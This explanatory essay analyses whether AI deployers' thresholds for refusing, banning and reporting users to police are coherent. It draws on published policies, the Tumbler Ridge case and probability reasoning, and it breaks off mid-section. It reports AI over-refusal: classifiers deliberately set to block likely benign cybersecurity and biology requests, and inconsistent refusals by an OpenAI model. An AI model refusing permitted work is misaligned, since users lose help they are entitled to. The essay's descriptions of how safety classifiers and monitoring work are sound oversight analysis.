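# Consistency between refusal, ban and referral thresholds in AI misuse enforcement

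## Refusing, banning and reporting: what consistency between the steps means

A deployer is a company that offers an AI model to users and enforces rules on its use. OpenAI deploys ChatGPT, and Anthropic deploys Claude. Both forbid certain uses, such as planning violence or writing malicious software. When they suspect one, they can decline to answer, close the user's account or, rarely, tell the police. A deployer's possible responses, ordered from mildest to most severe, are the steps of its enforcement ladder. The deployer replaces a milder response with the next harsher one when its suspicion reaches a certain level. Where it sets each level depends on how likely it thinks harm is and how bad it thinks its own mistakes would be.

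The question became public in February 2026, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect from ChatGPT in June 2025 without referring her to the police (*OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, then said he would ask the company's leaders about their "thresholds of escalation" (Engadget, *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*).

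### The steps and who decides them

The mildest step is to answer but leave something out. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to discuss violence for factual, historical or educational reasons while omitting operational detail, and to refuse outright when a request for instructions, tactics or planning could meaningfully enable an attack. In both cases the model responds on the spot, according to dispositions it acquired in training, and nobody consults a numerical cutoff. The model's threshold, if it has one, is the point at which its behaviour changes, and its makers control that point only indirectly.

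Other mild steps depend on a classifier, a separate automated system that checks the conversation for a particular kind of violation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the standing text that Claude receives before it replies and, in limited cases, can stop the reply.

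A classifier can also hand the request to a weaker model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic considers the weaker model's answer a far better experience than a refusal, so it treats this step as milder than refusing. It told users about these switches, but at first it did not disclose similar ones for some requests on advanced AI development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company made those visible too within days and apologised. Hidden switches make a classifier's mistakes more harmful, because a researcher who is wrongly downgraded may rely on the worse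 answer and has no reason to complain.

In more severe steps, the deployer acts on the account. Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules. For businesses that connect their own software to Claude, the warnings depend on thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Anthropic may also temporarily apply stricter filters to repeat offenders, which its *Our Approach to User Safety* describes as raising the sensitivity of the detection models. This step is unusual because it lowers the threshold for another step. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

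A suspension removes access temporarily, and a ban removes it permanently unless an appeal succeeds. At OpenAI, trained staff review conversations that an automated system flags, reading them in context and looking for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case up for closer review, or find an offence that warrants a ban. If they find one, OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Companies cannot have staff review every ban this closely. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Many of those bans may have had little to do with danger, since Anthropic also bans accounts opened from countries it does not serve.

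The top step is referral, in which the deployer reports a user to the police or another authority on its own initiative. Handing over records because a court demands them does not count. OpenAI investigates the more serious cases in depth using structured criteria, consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones, and notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". According to Rijo, it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Senior staff may make the final decision. In the Tumbler Ridge case, employees debated a referral and OpenAI's leadership decided against it, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026).

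Different people or systems decide at each step, and they have different information. A classifier may assess one exchange where a reviewer reads weeks of them. For that reason alone, the estimated risk can change considerably between refusal, ban and referral, even if everyone's standards stay the same.

### A smoke alarm with two thresholds

To introduce the vocabulary, suppose a block of flats has a smoke alarm that can beep and, if the signs are bad enough, also call the fire brigade. Over some years, its sensor detects smoke 1,000 times, 40 times from fires and 960 times from burnt toast.

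The base rate is how common the harmful event is in the whole group, before considering evidence about any particular case. Here it is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the odds here are 40 to 960, or about 0.04. Odds and probability are nearly equal for rare events, but the difference grows as the probability rises. Probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90% correspond to odds of 0.25, 1 and 9.

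Whenever there is smoke, the alarm uses its heat and density to estimate the probability of a fire. To keep the arithmetic easy, the alarm in this example can give only three estimates.

| Estimated probability of fire | Times the alarm gave it | Actual fires | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | None |
| 10% | 160 | 16 | Beep |
| 40% | 40 | 16 | Beep and call |

These estimates are calibrated, meaning that they match frequencies. Of the 160 cases rated 10%, one in ten turned out to be a fire. But calibration alone doesn't make an alarm useful. If 4% of all cases were fires, an alarm that rated every case 4% would also be calibrated, yet it wouldn't help anyone tell which cases were more likely to be fires.

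The owner has set the alarm to beep above 5% and to call above 20%. If the owner chose well, these are action thresholds. An action threshold is the probability of harm above which a step is better than the milder step before it. Here, beeping is better than silence above 5%, and calling is better than only beeping above 20%.

Each step can produce two kinds of error. A false alarm is a step taken when there was no danger, and a miss is a danger for which the step was not taken. The alarm beeps 200 times, of which 168 are false alarms, and stays silent through 8 fires. It calls the brigade 40 times, of which 24 are false alarms, and fails to call for 24 fires, though in 16 of those the residents at least heard a beep. The same fire can therefore be a success for one step and a miss for the next, so an error rate for "the alarm", or for a company's "safety system", means little unless the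 step is specified.

If the owner lowers the threshold for calling to 8%, fires without a call fall from 24 to 8, but wasted call-outs rise from 24 to 168. Every setting of this sensor involves this trade-off, though a better sensor would ease it.

Deployers make the same trade-off, sometimes openly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block requests it knew were likely benign, so that they would miss fewer harmful ones, and made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months after the launch, the company cut the number of blocks in biology by about 85% to reduce false alarms. A fall in blocks does not by itself prove that a threshold has moved, because a classifier that more reliably distinguishes vaccine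 researchers from poisoners will also block less.

A sensible owner might set a fire alarm to beep at one probability of fire and call the brigade at another, because the two steps do different amounts of harm when there is no fire. A needless beep annoys people for a minute, while a needless call-out takes an engine away from somebody else's fire. The harm of a false alarm is the extra harm a step does when there is no danger, and the benefit of a step is the extra harm it prevents when the danger is real. Both are measured against the next milder step, so the benefit of calling the brigade is whatever the engines save beyond what the beep would have saved. An owner who sets the call at a 20% chance of fire, or odds of 1 to 4, is judging that one needed call-out does as much good as four wasted ones do harm.

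### What a company commits itself to

Now suppose that a deployer is in the owner's place. It bans users when it thinks there is at least a 10% chance that they will attack someone, and refers them to the police when it thinks the chance is at least 60%. These figures are invented, because deployers publish phrases such as "imminent and credible" without percentages. A user whom the deployer puts at 30% falls in the ban-only range, the probabilities at which it bans but does not refer. What does that decision imply about the user, and about the deployer?

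A company can consistently ban a user without reporting him, though many people's first reaction is that anyone dangerous enough to ban is dangerous enough to report. If the company bans at a 10% chance of an attack and reports at 60%, its decision means that it puts this user's chance somewhere between the two. The thresholds differ because the company weighs the harm of a mistake differently for each step. A 60% threshold is odds of 1.5 to 1, which implies that the company thinks a mistaken referral does one and a half times as much harm as a warranted one prevents. A 10% threshold is odds of 1 to 9, so it thinks a mistaken ban does only a ninth of the harm that a warranted ban prevents.

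People may disagree with the company about how much harm each kind of error does. A critic might say that a police visit is a minor harm compared with a shooting, and a civil libertarian might answer that some of these visits end with an innocent person in a cell. Neither argument shows that the company is contradicting itself. Whenever the thresholds rise from step to step and all apply to the same probability, some weighting of the possible errors will justify them.

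Anyone who accuses the company of inconsistency therefore needs more facts. These might include what the company has said elsewhere about the harm of a mistaken report, or evidence that it used one estimate of the risk when it decided on the ban and another when it decided against the referral.

### Coherence, and what it is not

Thresholds are coherent when one set of probabilities and one set of error costs could jointly justify them all. In full, for a given kind of harm, this asks three things:

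- Each case has a single probability of the harmful event on the evidence available, whichever step is under discussion.
- Each step has a single cost of a false alarm and a single benefit, both greater than zero, and these stay the same from case to case.
- With those numbers, the step that the deployer's thresholds pick out is, in every case, the one with the least expected harm.

The word "could" makes this a weak requirement. Nobody at the company needs to have written such numbers down, or to agree with them if shown them.

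Enforcement decisions can still be inconsistent if they rely on different estimates of the same risk. Suppose a manager justifies a ban by putting the risk that a user will commit an attack at 30%, and on the same day and the same evidence justifies not calling the police by putting it at 2%. No weighting of the harms from wrong decisions can reconcile these estimates, because both are for the same attack. Both decisions may still have been right. If the referral threshold were 60%, the 30% estimate alone would have supported both banning the user and not calling the police.

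Thresholds can be coherent even when the probability estimates are wrong. If the smoke alarm's sensor is faulty and reports ten times the true probability, the alarm will call the brigade whenever the real chance of fire passes 2% rather than 20%, but the thresholds will be as coherent as before. Finding the fault requires a record of what happened after each alarm. That record is used to check calibration, and checking the thresholds requires a different kind of data.

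Coherence also doesn't guarantee equal treatment of similar users. Two teenagers might vent about a teacher in much the same spirit, but one uses slang that appeared mostly in real threats in the classifier's training data. The classifier puts the chance that he is a real threat at 15%, and his classmate's at 5%, so the deployer bans only him. The ladder is coherent because each teenager got the response that the thresholds prescribe for his estimate, but the banned one still has a fair complaint. A company could also treat all users alike and still be incoherent, if it applied the manager's two-number reasoning to every user it bans.

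Strictness is separate from consistency. A deployer that refuses at 1%, bans at 2% and refers at 3% is very strict, and one that waits for 50%, 80% and 95% is very lax, but both are consistent. When a company tightens its rules after a scandal or loosens them after complaints, it changes its view of the downsides or the risk, and that alone doesn't make it more or less consistent.

Consistent thresholds can still rest on values that hardly anyone would defend. A deployer might refuse at 1%, ban at 10% and refer at 99.9%. Because these thresholds rise, some weighting of harms would justify them. The referral threshold is equivalent to odds of 999 to 1, which implies that a mistaken referral does as much harm as 999 warranted ones prevent. If a warranted referral saves one life on average, the deployer counts one needless police visit as heavily as 999 deaths. The objection to this is moral,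 so a consistency test would not reveal it. In practice, it is hard to see how a chat log could support an estimate of 99.9%, so the deployer would never refer anybody.

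## Reading a deployer's thresholds out of its published policies

Deployers don't publish their thresholds as percentages, so an outsider has to reconstruct them from the wording of usage policies, privacy policies, help pages and announcements of various dates. A table with one row per enforcement step brings the relevant wording together.

### How to build the table

Each row records the enforcement step, the trigger copied word for word, the unit the company judges (a message, a conversation, an account or a person), who decides, what evidence they need, and how the user can appeal. The last column lists what the company doesn't state. If a policy doesn't mention who decides, the entry is "not stated", even if a newspaper has since reported who decided in one case. Such a report shows what the company did once, which may differ from what it has told users to expect.

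The verb in a trigger matters as much as the adjectives. A company that writes "we may report" is free to report anyone who fits the description, but it commits itself to doing so only if it writes "we report". OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it "may refer" imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. In April 2026 it wrote that "we notify law enforcement" of imminent and credible risks, so outsiders can now tell when to expect a referral, which they couldn't from the earlier wording.

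One company may need several tables, because its thresholds can differ by type of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*, a user who asks for child sexual abuse material may get a warning or a temporary suspension, and repeated violations may lead to permanent removal. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also commit the company to reporting "apparent" abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. US law requires this whether or not any harm is imminent. Using that reporting threshold for violence would greatly overstate how readily OpenAI reports threats.

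Policies on answering government requests also need to stay out of the referral row. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) compared the referral policies of six American companies. One of the six, Google, writes that it may give information to a government agency to prevent a death, and mentions bomb threats and school shootings. But the sentence appears under the heading "Requests for information in emergencies", so they interpret it as describing how Google responds when an agency asks.

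### OpenAI

Most of OpenAI's table comes from its April 2026 account of community safety and from the usage policies that took effect on 20 November. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists four changes, none of them to the enforcement steps, so an outsider can reasonably read the two documents together.

| Step | Trigger | Unit judged | Decider | Evidence | Appeal | Left unsaid |
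|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, or answer in part | Help that "could meaningfully enable violence" | Request, in the light of the conversation | Model | What the user has written | None mentioned | How likely misuse must be |
| Ban | "a bannable offense has occurred" | Account, then the user's other accounts | Trained staff, after an automated flag | Flagged content, surrounding conversation, behaviour over time | Yes | Which offences count; how sure staff must be |
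| Refer to the police | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Person | Trained staff; experts help with difficult cases | In-depth investigation using "structured criteria" | None mentioned | The criteria; how soon is imminent; who has the final say |

The ban row leaves out a second ground on which OpenAI can close an account. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access "where we reasonably believe it necessary" to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Staff could use this ground against a user who has broken no rule, because they need only reasonably expect harm, not determine that an offence has occurred.

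OpenAI also has more than one threshold for refusing. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced in October that ChatGPT would share information more conservatively when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. It was working to apply the same limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, with or without such signs. It would also restrict reconstructions of past mass attacks for all users, whatever their reason for asking. Only the rule about warning signs depends on how dangerous the user seems. If a history student gets a thin answer about a massacre, an outsider who counts that refusal as a sign of suspicion will misjudge the refusal threshold.

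OpenAI describes what its reviewers look at but not how many reviewers it has. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. If that is right, the threshold depends partly on staffing. Suppose a team can examine 100 cases a day and starts with the most worrying. If the number of flags doubles, a case has to look more worrying than before to be examined, even though the policy is the same.

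### Anthropic

Anthropic's wording comes from its *Usage Policy*, whose latest version took effect on 12 November 2026, and from its help page on warnings and appeals. The referral wording comes from its privacy policy, which Cheon and colleagues quote.

| Step | Trigger | Unit judged | Decider | Evidence | Appeal | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block or limit an answer | Not stated | Output | Automated safeguards | Not stated | None mentioned, but users in some fields can apply for adjusted safeguards | How likely misuse must be |
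| Warn | "if we believe their prompts are violating our Usage Policy" | Prompts; for API customers, the whole account | Not stated | For API customers, violations above a threshold | By email | The threshold |
| Throttle, limit, suspend or ban | "If we suspect that you may have violated our Usage Policy" | Account | Safeguards team | Not stated | By form, for suspensions and bans | How much suspicion each response needs |
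| Refer to the police | "good-faith belief" that the company reasonably needs to share the data to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property" | Not stated | Not stated | "the information available to us" | None mentioned | Whether harm must be imminent; whether a person reviews the case |

API customers are businesses and developers that connect their own software to Claude. To throttle an account is to slow down its use.

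The word "suspect" is fairly new. In the June 2024 version of its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic reserved these responses for cases where "we learn that you have violated" the rules. Taken literally, the change is large, because the new wording also covers innocent users who are wrongly suspected. But Anthropic still used "if we learn" on its transparency page in July 2026, where it also reported reversing 42,000 bans on appeal in half a year, so it cannot have meant "learn" literally.

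The newer wording may not mean that Anthropic bans people on weaker evidence. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks policy changes, notes that the company also added warnings and limits to the list of possible responses, and suspicion alone is a natural reason to warn somebody. But the same sentence in the policy covers terminating the account, and an outsider can't tell from it how much more suspicion a termination needs. The help page offers a hint by listing "repeated violations" among the reasons for a ban.

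Anthropic says more about blocks, telling users that running into one does not by itself indicate a violation. This suggests that the company needs less evidence to block a request than to sanction an account.

The referral row has the fewest entries, and Anthropic's consumer terms add no threshold to it, because they reserve the right to report users "at our sole discretion". The company appears to be more careful in practice than its terms require. In September 2026 a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun, and the authorities arrested her after Anthropic contacted them. Staff had reviewed the messages first, according to press reports cited by Cheon and colleagues, but no policy they found promises such a review. The table entry should therefore remain "not stated", because reviewing one case does not commit the company to reviewing others.

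### Six companies compared

Cheon and colleagues did a similar exercise for referrals alone, at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. In October 2026 they collected the companies' privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and documents on government requests, and analysed 27 of them. Three of the researchers independently classified each company's wording on eight points (48 judgements each), including the severity of the harm, its imminence, who decides and whether the user hears about the referral afterwards. On imminence, for example, they judged whether the company limits referral to risks that are about to occur, mentions imminence without limiting referral to it, or doesn't mention it.

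OpenAI was the only company to limit referral to imminent risks and the only one to state that people decide whether to refer. No company disclosed which facts decide a referral, required an identifiable target, or promised to tell users that it had referred them. Users can hardly contest a referral they never hear about, so the missing appeal route in the tables above is not a drafting oversight.

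The other four companies give less detail. Google may share personal information outside the company if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to protect rights, property or safety, but it doesn't name the police as a recipient. xAI may disclose information to protect the personal safety of "any person", and doesn't say who decides or how certain they must be. Meta lists seven situations in which it shares information with the authorities and others, ranging from unauthorised use of its products to a risk of death. Microsoft mentions emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury, but it may also report crimes against itself, its staff or its customers. Its wording comes from a company-wide question-and-answer page, and nothing in the documents confirms that the page covers conversations with its chatbot, Copilot.

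Companies can be more specific. Meta has a separate system that alerts parents when a teenager's chats suggest self-harm, and it promises that staff will review each flagged chat before an alert goes out. It adds that if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, "we'll err on the side of caution and alert the parent". This gives no numerical threshold, but it shows that Meta would rather send an unnecessary alert than miss a teenager at risk. None of the referral passages that Cheon and colleagues reproduce is as explicit about which error the company prefers.

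All three evaluators agreed on 41 of the 48 final judgements (85%), and they split two to one on the rest. In the first round, all three found that OpenAI did not limit referral to imminent risks, because its privacy policy also allows sharing on wider grounds. The team then adopted a rule that provisions specifically about referral take precedence over general ones, and re-judged the seven entries it affected. This time all three found that OpenAI did limit referral to imminent risks. Their agreement shows that they applied the rule consistently, as the authors acknowledge, but it can't show that the rule is right.

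### Narrow notices beside broad privacy policies

OpenAI describes its referrals in two places. Its April 2026 safety notice gives an imminent and credible risk to others as the ground for referral. Its US privacy policy, updated in September 2026, allows it to share personal data with government authorities to protect its rights or property, to protect public safety, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that a user has broken its terms or the law. Readers will think the police hear only about planned violence if they read just the notice, or that the police could hear about almost anything if they read just the privacy policy.

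Cheon and colleagues found that no company states which of its documents prevails. The notice might prevail because it deals specifically with this subject, and readers generally expect a specific rule to override a general one. But the privacy policy might prevail because it is newer, and OpenAI did not narrow it when it had the chance. If the general provisions prevail, none of the six companies limits referral to imminent risks.

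The safety notice and the privacy policy may not conflict. OpenAI writes that it notifies the police *when* conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk, not *only when* they do. Most people would assume the "only", just as they would if a shop advertised refunds "when goods are faulty". Read strictly, though, the notice commits OpenAI to referring one group of users, and the privacy policy permits it to refer others. Cheon and colleagues recommend that companies write "only when" into their rules, or add a line to the privacy policy stating that referrals follow the safety notice.

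Companies have reasons to keep the broad wording. They cannot list every danger in advance, and a narrow rule might stop them from reporting a real attack or expose them to liability. But the broad wording is nearly useless for testing consistency, because almost any decision would comply with it. The practical solution is to enter both texts in the table and run each test twice. Suppose OpenAI referred a user over a vague threat with no sign that he would act soon. The referral would fall below OpenAI's threshold on the narrow reading but within the discretion it kept on the broad one. A critic who reports only the first result assumes that the narrow text gives the only grounds for referral, which OpenAI never wrote.

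### Turning words into probabilities

An outsider who has the right text still has to decide what its words mean. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, described this difficulty in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 he and his colleagues had written that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When an official asked what odds they meant, Kent said 65 to 35 in favour. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a sixteenfold difference in odds (0.25 to 4).

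Official definitions are of limited help. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" in a published table as a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked volunteers what probabilities they took from the panel's sentences, and many gave figures well below 90% for "very likely", even when they could consult the table. Legal terms vary too, and can be weaker than they sound. American federal judges surveyed for a 1982 article by McCauliff put "reasonable suspicion" at about 30% on average and "probable cause" at about 45%.

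The same word can also mean different probabilities for different events. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) found that people attach a higher number to a probability word when the event is common than when it is rare. Mass shootings are very rare, so a reviewer might call a 5% chance of one "credible", though she would never call a 5% chance of rain credible.

The following ranges are illustrative. Each runs from roughly the lowest to the highest figure a manager could plausibly defend as what the words mean, and others might reasonably move either end.

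| Wording | Probability of what | Low reading | High reading | In odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "suspect that you may have violated" (Anthropic) | A past violation | 5% | 50% | 0.05 to 1 |
| "learn that you have violated" (Anthropic, 2024) | A past violation | 80% | 99% | 4 to 99 |
| "determine that a bannable offense has occurred" (OpenAI) | A past violation | 50% | 95% | 1 to 19 |
| "credible risk" (OpenAI) | Future violence | 5% | 75% | 0.05 to 3 |
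| "good-faith belief" (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft) | Future harm | 1% | 95% | 0.01 to 19 |

The range for "credible" is wide enough that a company could say it acts on credible risks with a referral threshold of either 5% or 75%. With a 5% threshold, the company implies that a mistaken referral does a nineteenth of the harm that a warranted one prevents. With a 75% threshold, it implies that a mistaken referral does three times the harm that a warranted one prevents, a ratio 57 times higher.

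"Good-faith belief" allows the widest range of probabilities. Anthropic must honestly believe that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, but the phrase hardly limits how likely that harm must be. One manager could sincerely believe disclosure was necessary at a 2% chance of a massacre, and another could sincerely deny it at 40%. The US Stored Communications Act, which lets communications providers disclose messages in an emergency, also requires a good-faith belief.

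"Imminent" is missing from the table because it concerns time. It cannot be converted to a probability until someone decides how many days it covers. Take a user with a 26% chance of carrying out an attack in the coming year. If the risk is spread evenly, his chance of attacking in any given week is about 0.5%. Two reviewers could agree entirely about this user and still give figures that differ by a factor of about fifty, if one reads "imminent" as "within a week" and the other reads it as "within a year".

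"Zero tolerance" doesn't correspond to a range of probabilities either. OpenAI writes that it has a zero-tolerance policy for using its tools to assist in committing violence. This means that users should expect no leniency once staff have established that they broke the rule, but it doesn't specify how sure staff must be to reach that finding. The threshold can't be any chance above zero, because OpenAI would then have to ban all its users. A company with zero tolerance for violence could still require 95% certainty.

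Ranges this wide make it hard to tell which thresholds a particular user crossed. Suppose, for simplicity, that bans and referrals both depend on the chance of an attack, and that the wording for each could mean anything from 20% to 80%, as it did for Kent's colleagues. Suppose the outsider also knows that the referral threshold is higher. The range in which a user is banned but not referred could still run from 20% to 80%, or be a single point wide. A user at 50% might fall inside that range, below both thresholds or above both. A critic who thinks the company should have referred this user to the police can't prove from the wording alone that it broke its own rule.

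### What an outsider can and cannot reconstruct

An outsider can often work out the order of a deployer's thresholds from its published policies. OpenAI's reviewers can dismiss a flag as low risk, so flagging must require less suspicion than banning. The company writes that most enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between itself and the user, and that it reserves in-depth investigation for a limited subset of cases. A referral must therefore require something that is missing from many cases that lead to bans for violence. This could be a higher probability of harm, more imminent harm or more serious harm.

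Some policy passages suggest only an upper or a lower limit for a threshold. OpenAI states that it may see a credible and imminent risk even if the user never explicitly discusses the target, means or timing of an attack. It would be difficult to be 95% sure of an attack without knowing any of those, so the referral threshold is probably well below 95%. This inference assumes that OpenAI applies the sentence as written, and it doesn't set a lower limit.

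The published texts contain no numerical threshold for any step at any of the six companies. They also omit what OpenAI's structured criteria are, how often two reviewers would reach the same decision on the same chat, and whether a manager can overrule them both. An outsider has to get those facts from the company's internal guidance and case files, or from someone with the power to demand them.

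## Identifying which event each step responds to

A ban threshold of 10% and a referral threshold of 60% are comparable only if both are probabilities of the same event. In the invented examples so far, that event was nearly always an attack. The events in published policies vary more. OpenAI bans users when an offence "has occurred" and refers them when others may soon come to harm. Its staff can be almost sure that a user broke a rule and still think that user is very unlikely to hurt anyone.

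### What each step could prevent

A refusal can stop an answer from adding to someone's ability to do harm, which safety researchers call uplift. OpenAI did not always test for uplift. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the company's models used to refuse if a request sought, or came close to seeking, instructions for wrongdoing. Under the newer policy, the test is whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". The old test gave inconsistent results. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when a request for details of how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same details, even though they would have been equally useful to a bomber in both cases.

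Intent still matters, because information does harm only if somebody uses it. Anthropic wants Claude to explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who says he plans to kill his sister with it. But Claude usually can't tell what a user intends. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, therefore recommends imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in 1,000, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. It can help with other tasks even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer could do little damage or is very useful to everyone else.

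Claude bases such a refusal on the proportion of dangerous people among everyone who might send the message. If one sender in 1,000 is dangerous and Claude refuses everyone, 999 of every 1,000 people it refuses are harmless. A refusal on these grounds is therefore very weak evidence for banning the sender.

Unless a ban is simply a punishment, its purpose is to prevent further misuse of the service. OpenAI's trigger is a past offence, which closing the account can't undo, but the offence is evidence that more would follow. It also matters whether the ban is meant to prevent further misuse by the account or by the person. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second ChatGPT account, which the company discovered only after the police released the shooter's name. The ban had ended misuse by the first account without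 keeping the person off the service.

A referral is meant to stop someone from hurting another person offline. OpenAI separates this from rule-breaking, saying its reviewers determine whether the flagged activity breaks its policies "and/or indicates that a user may carry out an act of violence". The "and/or" allows for a user who breaks the rules but is no danger to anyone, and for a dangerous user who breaks no rule, such as a man who mentions a plan to attack his brother while asking for help with a tax return.

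Laws in different jurisdictions can define the referral event differently. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) compares two such laws. The exception in the US Stored Communications Act covers emergencies that involve danger of death or serious physical injury and require disclosure without delay. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to inform the authorities promptly of content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety. According to Van Dort, the European duty covers more situations because it doesn't depend on an emergency. A deployer subject to both laws might need two referral thresholds for the same user.

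### One user with three probabilities

Suppose a man has spent two weeks telling a chatbot how much he hates his former landlord, and now asks how to find out where the landlord lives. A reviewer might make these estimates:

| Event | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The answer gives real help to someone who means harm | 6% | Most people who ask this are harmless, and the address is easy to find anyway |
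| He breaks the rules again within 90 days if his account stays open | 60% | He has already ignored two warnings |
| He physically injures someone within 90 days | 0.6% | Many people hate a landlord, and very few attack one |

The reviewer can consistently give 60% for one event and 0.6% for another. The man could rant at the chatbot for years and never attack the landlord, or attack him without using the chatbot again, using an address he already had. Any of the three events can happen with or without the others, so any three probabilities are compatible.

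Suppose the deployer refuses at 5%, bans at 50% and refers at 20%, each for its own event. It will refuse this request and ban the man, but it won't call the police. A referral threshold below the ban threshold would be odd if both applied to the same probability, but here it means only that the deployer is more willing to act on a possible injury than on possible rule-breaking.

The manager who put the risk at 30% when banning a user and at 2% when deciding against a referral would likewise have been consistent if the 30% had been the chance of further misuse. This excuse is easy to abuse because a company can reconcile almost any two figures by claiming afterwards that they referred to different events. An outsider should accept it only if the company defined the events before it made the decisions.

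### Why a narrower event is never likelier

Probability estimates for different events can still contradict each other. An attack this week is also an attack at some time, so a reviewer who puts the chance of an attack this week at 5% can't put the chance of an attack ever at 3%. Adding a condition to an event can't raise its probability, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A). A company can't justify breaking this rule by pointing to the harm of false alarms, because the rule doesn't depend on harms.

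The rule shows how much the wording of a referral policy can matter. Suppose a user has named a victim, a weapon and a day, and a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that he will ever attack anyone. The table adds one condition at a time, with invented figures for how often each would hold.

| Event | Chance that the added condition holds | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| He attacks someone at some time | | 10% |
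| and does so within 30 days | 30% | 3% |
| and the victim is the person he named | 60% | 1.8% |
| and he uses the weapon he mentioned | 50% | 0.9% |
| and he does it on the day he gave | One third | 0.3% |

A 20% threshold is far stricter for the event in the last row than for the event in the first. Even if the reviewer became certain that this man would attack someone within 30 days, the chance of the attack happening exactly as he described it would be only 10% (60% × 50% × one third), so a deployer that applied the threshold to the last row's event would not refer him.

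People ask about target, means and timing because someone who has settled them has probably thought seriously about an attack. The details are therefore evidence that raises the probability of every event in the table. Before the man gave them, the reviewer might have put his chance of ever attacking anyone at 0.2%, which is less than the 0.3% she now gives to the exact attack. That doesn't break the rule, which applies only to estimates made on the same evidence. But details also make the event more specific, and it is easy to confuse these two roles because a detailed story tends to feel likelier than a vague one. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

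OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account may show how dropping conditions can change a referral decision. O'Leary wrote that in June 2025 the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account, but that it would refer the same account under its newer criteria, which don't require the user to have discussed a target, means and timing. OpenAI could have reached the opposite decision without lowering any numerical threshold. If reviewers had been treating the target, means and timing as part of the event, removing them would have raised the probability they assigned to the event based on the same chats.

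When OpenAI reworded its referral policy between August 2025 and April 2026, it also changed the event the policy responds to. *Helping people when they need it most* had described the harm as "serious physical", and the new wording drops those words. Read literally, it covers many more kinds of harm, including fraud, though the April notice is about violence and OpenAI probably didn't intend the change. "Planning" differs from both versions because a reviewer can find it in a chat, whereas the harm hasn't happened yet.

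### Severity tiers and the warning grid

Many weather forecasters already combine severity with likelihood by using a risk matrix, a grid with a column for each level of severity, a row for each level of likelihood and a warning level in each cell. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, propose rules for making such grids coherent.

One of their examples is a warning service for heavy rain in Sydney. Its severity categories are more than 100, 150 and 200 mm in a day, and its likelihood categories begin at 0%, 10%, 40% and 70%. For each severity column, the forecaster picks the row that matches the forecast likelihood, then issues the highest warning among the chosen cells. In one forecast, the chance of more than 100 mm is 66%, which falls in the "likely" row, and the result is an orange warning.

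Each category contains the more severe ones, so a day with 210 mm counts in all three columns. To show why this matters, Taggart and Wilke consider what would happen if moderate, severe and extreme rain were separate categories. A forecast of 9% for each would give no warning, because each is below 10%. A forecast of 11% for moderate rain and 0% for the other two would give a yellow warning. Yet the first forecast implies a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, and the second only 11%.

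A deployer could make the same mistake with violence. Suppose it refers any user who reaches 10% in any tier of severity.
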